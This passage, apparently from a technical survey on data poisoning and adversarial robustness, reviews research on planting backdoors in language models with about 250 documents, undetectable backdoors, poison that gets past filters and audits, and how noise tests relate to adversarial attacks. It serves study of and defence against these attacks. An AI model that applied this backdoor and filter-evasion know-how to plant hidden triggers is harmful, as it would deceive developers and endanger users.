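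The intuition is that once one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples will usually include a poisoned one. If the conjecture is true, partition votes are close to the best possible defence. The developer can divide the N training examples into N/n parts, each just large enough to train an accurate model, and the models' vote withstands a number of changes proportional to N/n.

Wang and colleagues prove the rule for several simplified problems. In one, the learner can only memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs. It needs on the order of m examples to see any particular input, and an attacker who can change about N/m examples can alter every copy of that input. They also prove the rule for data in which each class forms a bell curve with the same spread in every direction.

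A more general argument starts from two possible truths whose distributions are a total-variation distance δ apart. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples. An attacker can make N examples from one look like N examples from the other by changing about δN of them. If 1/δ examples are also enough to tell them apart, then 1/δ and δN fit the conjecture exactly.

With noisy labels, a learner may need more than 1/δ examples. If an input's correct label appears 51% of the time, a learner needs roughly 10,000 copies to identify it reliably, so the rule would put the lethal dose for a million copies at around 100. But the correct label leads by about 20,000 among a million copies, so an attacker has to flip about 10,000 labels to reverse a simple majority. The gap between the rule's estimate and the actual lethal dose widens as the label gets noisier, so no single constant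 can make the rule fit every case. Partition votes can benefit from the same effect. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's 3,000 weak models had a larger median radius than their 1,200 stronger ones.

The conjecture suggests that a practical way to improve a defence is to find a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tried this by changing only the data augmentation, the altered copies of training images that help a model learn from few examples. This doubled the certified robustness of partition votes on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs, without reducing accuracy on either.

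## Checking whether a bound counts a share or a number, and whether it covers rare inputs

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Random garbage can make up a fifth of the tokens and do little harm, but an attacker who adds 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model that trains on 260 billion tokens. A robustness claim can fail to cover such an attack because it rests on the assumption that the attacker needs some minimum share of the data, or because it limits only the average error, to which a few rare inputs contribute almost nothing.

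### Random noise in pretraining data

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with the design and size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on a web dataset of about 8 billion tokens (*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*). They added random tokens as 1%, 5% or 20% of the data to imitate the garbled text that web crawlers pick up. They measured the loss on clean text, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

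The loss rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. If the loss is 3, a 1% rise means the probability of the right token falls by about 3% on average. Part of the rise occurs only because noise takes up training time. The gap was even smaller when Ru and colleagues compared models after the same number of steps on clean text.

The proposed explanation is that gibberish and real text do not overlap. A model can spread its guesses over the whole vocabulary when it has just read gibberish and still predict English when it has just read English, so learning from gibberish hardly interferes with learning English.

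However, a small rise in loss doesn't guarantee good results on other tasks. Ru and colleagues fitted simple linear classifiers to the models' internal features and tested them on four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and between 71.1% and 71.3% for the three noisy ones. They also trained a model on data with 5% noise from a narrow range of tokens. It had a lower loss on clean text than the model with 5% uniform noise, but its accuracy was only 69.8%. This difference disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier, so the effect may be fragile.

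Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows with the corruption rate ε, in models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. Their measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text approximately follows a power law,

Δ(ε) ≈ Cεᵃ,

where the exponent a is generally not a whole number and changes with the size of the model and the length of training.

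The simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, the parameters shift by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero, so this shift raises that loss roughly in proportion to ε². Cutting the poison tenfold would then cut the damage a hundredfold. With a smaller exponent, low corruption rates do more damage than this theory predicts.

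Halder and colleagues show how a fractional exponent can arise in a form of linear regression where rare examples carry much of the information. The learner caps the influence of each example. A higher cap preserves more of the information in rare clean examples but also gives the poison more influence, so the best cap depends on the amount of poison, ε. For one setting of the model, the damage grows like ε when data are plentiful compared with the number of parameters, and like √ε when they are not. Reducing ε a hundredfold therefore reduces the damage a hundredfold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. Halder and colleagues offer the link to language models as a hypothesis.

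These experiments used a backdoor attack, in which each poisoned example contained a fixed string of characters followed by random text or, in other runs, by French. But the power law describes only performance on clean text. A corruption rate of 0.00016% is enough to plant a backdoor, yet even with an exponent of 1, it would do about 1/31,000 as much damage to that performance as a 5% rate, which is far too little to notice.

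### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents when a model trains on more data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

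The backdoor makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document starts with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 means the text is visibly broken. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

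| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | 100 documents | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | fail | succeed |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | fail | succeed |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | fail | succeed |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | fail | succeed |

An attack on the largest model can succeed with 250 documents. A developer who measured the attack on the smallest model and assumed that the attacker always needs 0.0035% of the tokens would expect it to take about 5,400.

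The experiment puts the threshold between 100 and 250 documents for datasets from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, so the number may not be exactly constant. It could rise by a factor of up to 2.5 across those dataset sizes, roughly as the fourth root of the amount of data, without contradicting the results. The results clearly exclude growth in proportion to the data, which would be a factor of 43.

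In a smaller set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack took more examples when many were in the same training batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour.

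The pattern also holds for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A formula they fitted to the results puts the increase at only about 30 to about 34 for an 80% success rate, though they warn that other formulas would fit about as well. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they taught to answer in German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more. With 1,000 examples, lowering it sixteenfold raised the number needed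 from 20 to 90.

Training on clean data after the attack weakens the backdoor. In Pythia, the attack's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, and how fast it fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in. In Llama, it fell almost to zero when all the poison came first and about 100,000 clean examples followed. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. Safety training probably protects less against planted behaviour that it doesn't address.

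Souly and colleagues chose simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, partly because they could measure them during pretraining. A backdoor that makes an AI agent carry out a harmful plan in a particular situation might need many more examples. They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives the full safety training of a commercial model. They cite earlier work in which backdoors from fine-tuning survived safety training, especially in larger models, but the evidence for backdoors from pretraining is mixed.

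Getting 250 documents into a training set looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens from Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share needed to attack the 13-billion-parameter model. But Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether the documents would get past a developer's filters.

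### Why so few poisoned examples can be enough

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how strong a trigger must be when the poisoned share is small. The clean data in their model form two bell-curve clusters, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those examples a distance α in a fixed direction, and relabels them as the other class. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. The attack succeeds if the trained classifier assigns the wrong class to new examples with the same shift.

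A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x + c and picks a class by the sign. Each poisoned example shifts the weights w along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to the trigger's size α. If a share π of the training examples are poisoned, the weights shift by about πα in total. Adding the trigger to a new input then changes the output by about πα × α, or πα². To keep this effect the same as π shrinks, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

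A neural network can also learn which features of the input to look for. Seddik and Seddik represent this with a single neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c,

in which u is the direction that the neuron looks for and b sets how strongly it responds. If u points along the trigger, the poison gives b a size of about πα². The squared term is about α² for an input that contains the trigger, so the effect on the output is about πα⁴. The attacker now only has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/4).

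Suppose an attacker cuts the poisoned share from 1% to 0.0001%, a factor of 10,000. The trigger must then be 100 times as strong against the linear classifier, but only 10 times as strong against the neuron that learns the feature. In both cases, accuracy on clean inputs changes only by an amount of order π², so it barely reveals the attack.

Seddik and Seddik tested the prediction on bell-curve data, some of it matching the averages and spreads of three image datasets. For poisoned shares from 1% to 36%, the required trigger strength followed the two power laws closely. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the neuron and 15% of the time against the linear classifier when the data had the statistics of MNIST digits, 1% of it was poisoned and the trigger had strength 1. Small neural networks showed a similar gap between training that can change the features and training that can't.

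This partly explains the language-model results, but it doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. In the theory, the trigger must still get stronger as the poisoned share falls. Between the smallest and largest datasets of Souly and colleagues, the share fell by a factor of 43, which would require a trigger about 2.6 times as strong, yet the same kind of trigger worked throughout. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it includes the poisoned share but not the number of poisoned examples. It fixes the feature direction in advance at the best one for detecting the trigger, and a phrase in a document has no obvious equivalent of trigger strength. Souly and colleagues suggest another partial explanation, that larger models learn from fewer examples and this may offset the dilution.

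A stronger trigger does not always help the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, consider an attacker who can use any trigger during training but only a fixed one later, such as a sticker of limited size on a road sign. For a linear model with squared loss, the average weight that the model learns along the trigger direction is approximately

Aα/(B + Cα²),

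where A, B and C depend on the data and the poisoned share. The weight rises with α at first, then falls. Once the training trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, and the weaker trigger in later use no longer changes the answer. They observed the same peak in an image network with 5% poisoned data. A developer who searches the training data only for conspicuous triggers may therefore miss the ones that work best.

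### The cost of certifying against 250 documents

The guarantee for Levine and Feizi's partition vote is stated as a number of documents, because each document can affect only one of many separately trained models. An attacker with 250 documents can put each in a different part of the data and corrupt 250 models. If all the models originally agree, at least 501 are needed to guarantee that the result stays the same, since 500 could split into a tie and 501 leave 251 uncorrupted votes against 250.

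If 501 models split 260 billion tokens evenly, each gets about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for one model trained on all the tokens. The smaller models would be about a fifth of the size of the GPT-2 models in the noise experiments.

Even this assumes a unanimous vote, which is unlikely when several next words are reasonable. If 60% of the models prefer one token and 40% another, the first token still wins after 250 votes change only if there are more than 2,500 models. Each model then has about 104 million tokens to train on, enough for a model with 5 million parameters. A longer reply doesn't let the attacker corrupt more models, but certifying the whole reply requires a large enough lead at every token.

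The calculation assumes that a single document can make a model give any answer. The experiments suggest that this is far too pessimistic, since an attack with 100 documents failed even on the smallest models. If somebody could prove that every model withstands any 100 documents, an attacker with 250 could corrupt at most two models, and five unanimous models would be enough. Each would have 2.6 billion parameters and be trained on 52 billion tokens. But one failed attack doesn't prove that every other attack with 100 documents would fail, and without that proof the guarantee requires hundreds of small models.

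### Why a bound on average error does not exclude a backdoor

Many guarantees limit the average error on new data, like the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues for filtered training data. Let p be the share of inputs that contain the trigger, e₁ the error rate on those inputs and e₀ the error rate on all others. The average error is

e = (1 − p)e₀ + pe₁.

If a guarantee limits the average error e to at most B, it limits e₁, the error rate on inputs containing the trigger, only to at most B/p, where p is the share of inputs that contain the trigger. Suppose B is 1% and one input in a million contains the trigger. Then B/p is 10,000, which places no limit on e₁ because an error rate can't exceed 1. The model could be wrong every time the trigger appears, and this would add at most 0.0001 percentage points to the average error. To ensure that e₁ is at most 10%, the guarantee would have to limit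 the average error to 0.00001%, far below the ordinary error rate of almost any model.

If ordinary users never type the trigger, p is zero in the data the guarantee describes. Even a proof that poisoning leaves the average error unchanged would not then rule out a backdoor that always works. The attacker decides when to use the trigger, so its rarity in ordinary data doesn't limit how often they can use it.

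Ordinary tests have the same weakness. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with the clean original on eight standard benchmarks, and the scores differed by at most one percentage point. When they tested one of the fine-tuned Llama models for the backdoor, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all the rest.

A certificate for an individual prediction can rule out a backdoor, but only for the input it covers. The share of test images that Rose and Oprea certified is an average over a test set, so the developer can't use it to determine whether the next input, which may contain a trigger, can be certified. The developer has to compute a certificate for each input the model receives in use, including any trigger it contains, and decide what the system should do when an input has no certificate.

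### Backdoors that no inspection can reveal

For some kinds of network, an attacker who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model can detect. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in 2022 by constructing such backdoors. When the tester can only submit inputs and read outputs, their construction requires only that one-way functions exist. When the tester can also see all the weights, their constructions cover only networks with a single hidden layer.

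*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. The first layer multiplies the input, a list of n integers, by a random matrix that compresses it to m numbers. Training leaves this matrix fixed. A malicious trainer generates the matrix together with a secret, nonzero list of integers z that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding z to any input x barely changes the output. An attacker could use this to make an input that should raise an alarm look harmless.

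Ordinary random matrices also have such lists, so the planted matrices have almost the same distribution as ordinary ones. The two distributions differ by an amount of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 100,000 and m = 1,000, that is 0.1, so someone who can see every weight and has to guess whether a model is clean or backdoored would be right at most about 55% of the time if the two are equally likely.

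Finding a suitable z without the secret is very hard under standard cryptographic assumptions about lattice problems. Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the closest pair of outputs an outsider can find efficiently with the outputs the trainer can produce. The ratio grows like 2^(n/m)/√(nm), which is about 10²⁶ in this example, before correcting for logarithmic factors and for how much the later layers distort distances. By contrast, they note that in one of the 2022 constructions an outsider can find better adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

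The theorem does not cover most language models. It requires a fixed random first layer, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The backdoor makes different inputs look alike, but doesn't let the attacker choose the model's output. The attacker also has to choose the random numbers used in training, which someone who only posts documents on the web cannot do.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot hide the trigger rule in this way. The trigger rule decides which inputs activate the backdoor. It may be as simple as "contains this phrase" or as complicated as a secret formula. The proof has a simple idea:

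1. The attacker gives the training algorithm examples, with labels that show whether each one should activate the backdoor.
2. If the attack works, the trained model activates on new inputs that satisfy the rule and not on others. Training has therefore learned the rule from the examples.
3. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.

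A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples is therefore too hard for the attacker to plant with examples. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. One rule was that the number in a secret position is at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, attackers planted this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. Both sides stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing, even though the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

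The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the defender has labelled examples. If the trigger is a random string of ten letters, a defender who has seen it a few times can easily recognise it, but one who hasn't would have to search through 26¹⁰ possibilities, which would take more than four years at a million guesses a second. Methods that use the model's weights can do better. Kaneko used one to propose likely triggers when the backdoor required several strings to be present at once. The defender could usually recover the rule for up to eight strings, but mostly failed for ten. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs around a secret instead of working only through the labels. It shows that a defender with enough examples can learn the rule, but not that the defender will notice the backdoor or find those examples.

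### Poison that survives filtering

Filtering out suspicious examples before training can miss poisoned ones that look ordinary. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several language models on ordinary-looking questions and short answers that covertly favoured a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The trained models often named the target when asked for their favourite country or president, while models trained on clean versions of the data almost never did. The effect appeared in nearly all combinations of target and model, but its strength varied widely.

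The attack survived all 11 defences applied to the data. One defence used a language model that was given the target and an exact description of the attack, and removed every example it flagged as suspicious. Another paraphrased every answer. A version of the attack that took effect only after a password also survived. Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed the attack, but they were less effective when it depended on a password.

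Clean data dilutes this poison, unlike the poison in the 250-document experiment. In most of the tests, all the training examples were poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the attack's success depended on the poisoned share: 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000. This is probably because clean examples directly counteract a general preference, but rarely contain a trigger and so have little influence on what the model does after one. An attacker with 250 documents may be able to plant a trigger in a very large dataset but not change the model's general opinions. To cover both attacks, a guarantee has to limit both the share and the number of poisoned examples, and name the behaviour it protects.

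## Reading a test with random noise

An attacker who cannot poison the training data can still alter the inputs to a finished model. Developers often test a model's robustness by adding random noise to its inputs. A model that fails this test is probably easy to attack too, but one that passes can still get most images wrong after a deliberate change much smaller than the noise.

### What noise tests and attacks measure

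The best-known noise test for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as pixel noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. For each kind c, the corruption error compares the classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

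where E and A are the error rates of the classifier and of AlexNet at each severity. The headline score, the mean corruption error or mCE, is the average over the 15 kinds as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a later and stronger network, scores 76.7.

A model can score better on corrupted images because it makes fewer mistakes on all images, even if corruption does it just as much damage. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, while AlexNet misclassifies 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra errors that corruption causes, ResNet-50 was no more robust than AlexNet.

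Small details of the test can also change the result. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network on the heaviest Gaussian noise, which adds a random error, drawn independently from a bell curve, to every pixel value. The network got 57% of images right when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which JPEG compression had slightly altered.

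An attack instead searches for the most harmful change to each image within a set distance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) defines the adversarial risk of a classifier f as

AR(f) = E[sup ℓ(f(x + δ), y)],

where ℓ is the loss, the expectation E is over images x with labels y, and the supremum is over all permitted changes δ. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of images on which some permitted change causes an error. Real attacks try only some of the permitted changes, so their success rate is a lower limit on the adversarial risk.

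### Why an attack needs so much less than noise

Suppose a linear classifier adds up d pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and chooses a class by comparing the total with a threshold. An attacker who can change each value by η can raise the values with positive weights and lower the others, which moves the total by dη. If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel, as the faulty voting machines' errors did in the election example, and the total typically moves by only √d·η. The attack therefore moves the total about √d times as far as random noise does, even though both change every pixel by the same amount.

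Suppose a classifier computes w·x + c and chooses a class by the sign. The decision boundary is flat, and the shortest path to it from the image x runs along w and has length r = |w·x + c|/‖w‖. Noise of length L in a random direction has a component of only about L/√d along w, where d is the number of input dimensions, and the rest has no effect on the answer. The noise therefore has to be about √d·r long before it often causes an error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) made this comparison between attacks and random noise for linear classifiers.

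A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 per value, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. The component of the noise along w follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. A flat boundary at distance r therefore gives an error rate of Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. Solving for r gives

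r = −σΦ⁻¹(0.01) = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23.

The noise has a length of about σ√d, or 39. The classifier is right on 99% of random changes of that length, but a deliberate change about 170 times smaller is enough to cause an error.

Nobody would notice a change of length 0.23. Spread evenly over the image, it alters each value by 0.0006, about a sixth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. An attacker who has to save the image in such a file can get the same effect by changing 15% of the values by one step, if all the weights are the same size.

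Doing better on the noise test moves the boundary surprisingly little. If the classifier gets one noisy copy in a million wrong, r is 0.48. At one in a billion, it is 0.60. Reducing the error rate ten-million-fold, from one in a hundred to one in a billion, makes the smallest successful attack only 2.6 times as large.

The attacker doesn't need full control of the image either. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) considers an attacker who can only combine m randomly chosen patterns. The smallest successful change is then about √(d/m) times r. If m is 1% of d, this is 10r, or 2.3 in the example, which is still far shorter than the noise.

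### Curved boundaries

The decision boundary of a neural network is not flat. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √(d/m) rule still holds, up to constant factors, if the boundary is flat enough. Their condition is

κr ≤ 0.2m/(ζd),

where the curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary everywhere, on either side. The factor ζ depends on m and on how often the rule may fail, and is close to 1 when m is large.

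Curvature matters because noise moves the image a long way sideways. Over a sideways distance L, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about L²/(2R). The noise in the example has a length of 39, so a radius of 3,200 is enough to bend the boundary by 0.23, which is its full distance from the image. Noise causes more errors than the flat formula predicts if the boundary bends towards the image, and fewer if it bends away. In the second case, the test makes the classifier look safer than it is.

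Fawzi and colleagues checked the rule on four image networks. They took the smallest successful change they could find within m random patterns and divided it by √(d/m)·r. The average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every m from d down to d/100, so the rule was accurate in this range.

The range doesn't include purely random noise, where m is 1 and the condition is much stricter. In the example, the radius would have to be at least 175,000, while the space of all possible images is only 388 across. So for pure noise, the theorem covers little more than flat boundaries, and the case for real networks depends on experiments.

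### Thousands of random changes against one attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks and noise on the same images. They trained small networks to distinguish pairs of classes in three datasets, and used two pretrained networks for ImageNet. For each image, they computed the direction in which the loss rises fastest and recorded the shortest step in that direction that changed the network's answer. They then tried 2,000 random changes up to two, five or ten times as long as that step.

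The last three rows of the table cover only the test images on which the attack succeeded, and give the share of those images for which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error. The figures for the first three datasets are medians over several pairs of classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 95.8% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
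| Attack succeeds | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Noise up to 2 times as long | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Noise up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Noise up to 10 times as long | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The bottom row overstates how many errors noise would reveal in an ordinary test, because it counts an image if even one of 2,000 tries causes an error. Sutton and colleagues show a picture of a cat on which 83 of the 2,000 largest changes caused an error, and one of an aeroplane on which only four did. A test that reported average accuracy on noisy copies would give 96% for the cat and 99.8% for the aeroplane.

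They also prove a bound for a flat boundary at distance r. If the noise is a random point in a ball of radius kr, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − 1/k²)^(d/2).

CIFAR-10 has a d of 3,072, so for noise ten times as long as the attack, the bound is one in ten million. At that rate, 2,000 random changes would almost never cause an error, but in the experiment they caused errors on 41% of the images. One likely reason is that the attack searched in a single direction, so it probably overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance was 60% of the attack's length, about one random change in 2,000 would cross a flat boundary. Curved boundaries may also have contributed.

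A test with random noise misses the weakness to attack only if typical images lie some distance from the decision boundary. Sutton and colleagues give a counterexample in which the two classes fill the two halves of a ball, with no gap between them. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a typical point is only about 1/√d from the dividing plane, and noise of a fixed length moves it towards or away from the plane by a similar amount. The share of errors under noise therefore stays above a fixed level however large d is.

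### Why a small error set can be close to most inputs

There is also a general argument that errors should be nearby in the first place. In many high-dimensional distributions, any set that contains half the probability is close to almost every point, a property called concentration of measure. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use it as follows:

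1. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose it contains 1% of all inputs.
2. Widen E to include every point within a distance b. If the widened set contained less than half of all inputs, the rest would contain more than half, so almost every input would have to be within b of the rest. But no point in E is. For a large enough b, E is too big to be an exception, so the widened set must contain at least half of all inputs.
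3. Widen the set again. It now contains half of all inputs, so by concentration a further small distance takes in almost all the others.

An attacker can therefore turn almost any input into an error with a small change. If the inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction, half of them are within 2.33 of an error and 99% are within 4.65, whatever the shape of the error set E. By comparison, two typical inputs in 150,528 dimensions are about 549 apart.

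The argument assumes that the inputs are concentrated, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are. Suppose photographs form two tight clusters, 100 apart, each containing half of them. If all the classifier's errors are in the first cluster, photographs in the second may be safe because none of them is close to an error. The argument also does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors.

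For data poisoning, the assumption is much easier to meet. Here each point is a whole training set, and distance is the number of examples changed. If the m examples are drawn independently, the possible training sets are always concentrated. Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that if a deterministic learner has even a small chance of getting a chosen input wrong, an attacker can make the error almost certain by replacing about √m examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million examples, that is roughly 1,000, or 0.1%, and the replacements can all have correct labels. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist but doesn't give a fast way to find them.

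### One error set, measured in two ways

The tester makes noisy copies of an image by adding Gaussian noise to it, so the copies are always concentrated. Ford and colleagues can therefore apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality without assuming anything about real images or the classifier. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

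This doesn't prove that the clean image is close to an error. A classifier could be right within a distance of 38.96 from the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond it. The length of the noise is about 38.8 and typically varies by only 0.07, so the classifier would get about 1% of the noisy copies wrong. But an attacker would have to move the clean image more than 160 times as far as the flat formula predicts to cause an error.

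For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which the classifier got 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most images, the relationship between the two was close to what a flat decision boundary would predict. They conclude that noise errors and adversarial examples belong to the same error set. A noise test measures how much of the noise distribution this set covers, and an attack measures how close the set comes to the clean image.

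*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* likewise finds that adversarial examples often lie in large regions where the model is confidently wrong. A large region can still be hard to hit at random. For example, half of all space lies behind a flat boundary, but only 1% of the noise in the worked example crosses it.

The flat formula can also mislead if it is based on only one kind of mistake. In an example from Ford and colleagues, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong answer succeeded at 0.024.

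If noise and attacks exploit the same set of errors, making a model more robust to one should also make it more robust to the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, also reduced errors on noisy images, and that training on noise gave moderate protection against attack. Sutton and colleagues found that training on noise made little difference to the share of images on which an attack could fool the model, and that heavy noise lowered accuracy. These results may be compatible, because Sutton and colleagues counted every successful attack up to a length of 5. If training doubled the length of the shortest successful attack from 0.5 to 1, their count would stay the same.

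Noise tests can also expose defences that only hide gradients. Most attacks use the gradient to find a harmful direction. Some defences, such as compressing the image or resizing it at random, make the gradient useless without removing the errors, so the attack fails and the defence looks strong. Random noise doesn't use the gradient, so it can still reveal those errors. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences of this kind, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

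This check can be wrong. One adversarially trained network for MNIST digits became more robust to small attacks but not to noise, because its decision boundary was far from flat. A defence's failure to help with noise is a good reason to suspect it, but only an attack designed against the defence can show that it fails.

### What a pass and a fail each show

Sutton and colleagues stress that random noise reveals little and Ford and colleagues stress that it reveals a lot, but they used very different amounts of noise. For an ImageNet image, noise ten times as long as the attack has a standard deviation per pixel value of only 10/388, or 0.026, of the attack's length. In the worked example, the standard deviation is 0.43 of the attack's length, about 17 times as much. With a flat boundary, the lower noise level causes practically no errors and the higher one causes a 1% error rate.

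The test's usefulness therefore depends on how the noise per value compares with the attacker's corruption budget. Suppose a developer wants to know whether any error lies within 0.5 of an image. A flat boundary at that distance causes an error in about one in 3.5 million noisy copies when σ = 0.1, and in 2.3% of copies when σ = 0.25. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, the developer needs about 3/p copies without an error. That is about 10 million copies when σ = 0.1, but only 130 when σ = 0.25.

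Heavier noise is thus a far more informative test, but also a hard one to pass. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of σ = 0.15. It correctly classified 99.9% of the noisy training images, but only 77.5% of new noisy images.

| Result in Gaussian noise | What it shows about chance errors | What it shows about attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Errors are rare in the kind and amount of noise tested | No guarantee. If the boundary is nearly flat, the result gives a minimum distance to the nearest error |
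| Fail | Errors are common in that noise | Many noisy images are certainly close to an error, and the clean image probably is too |

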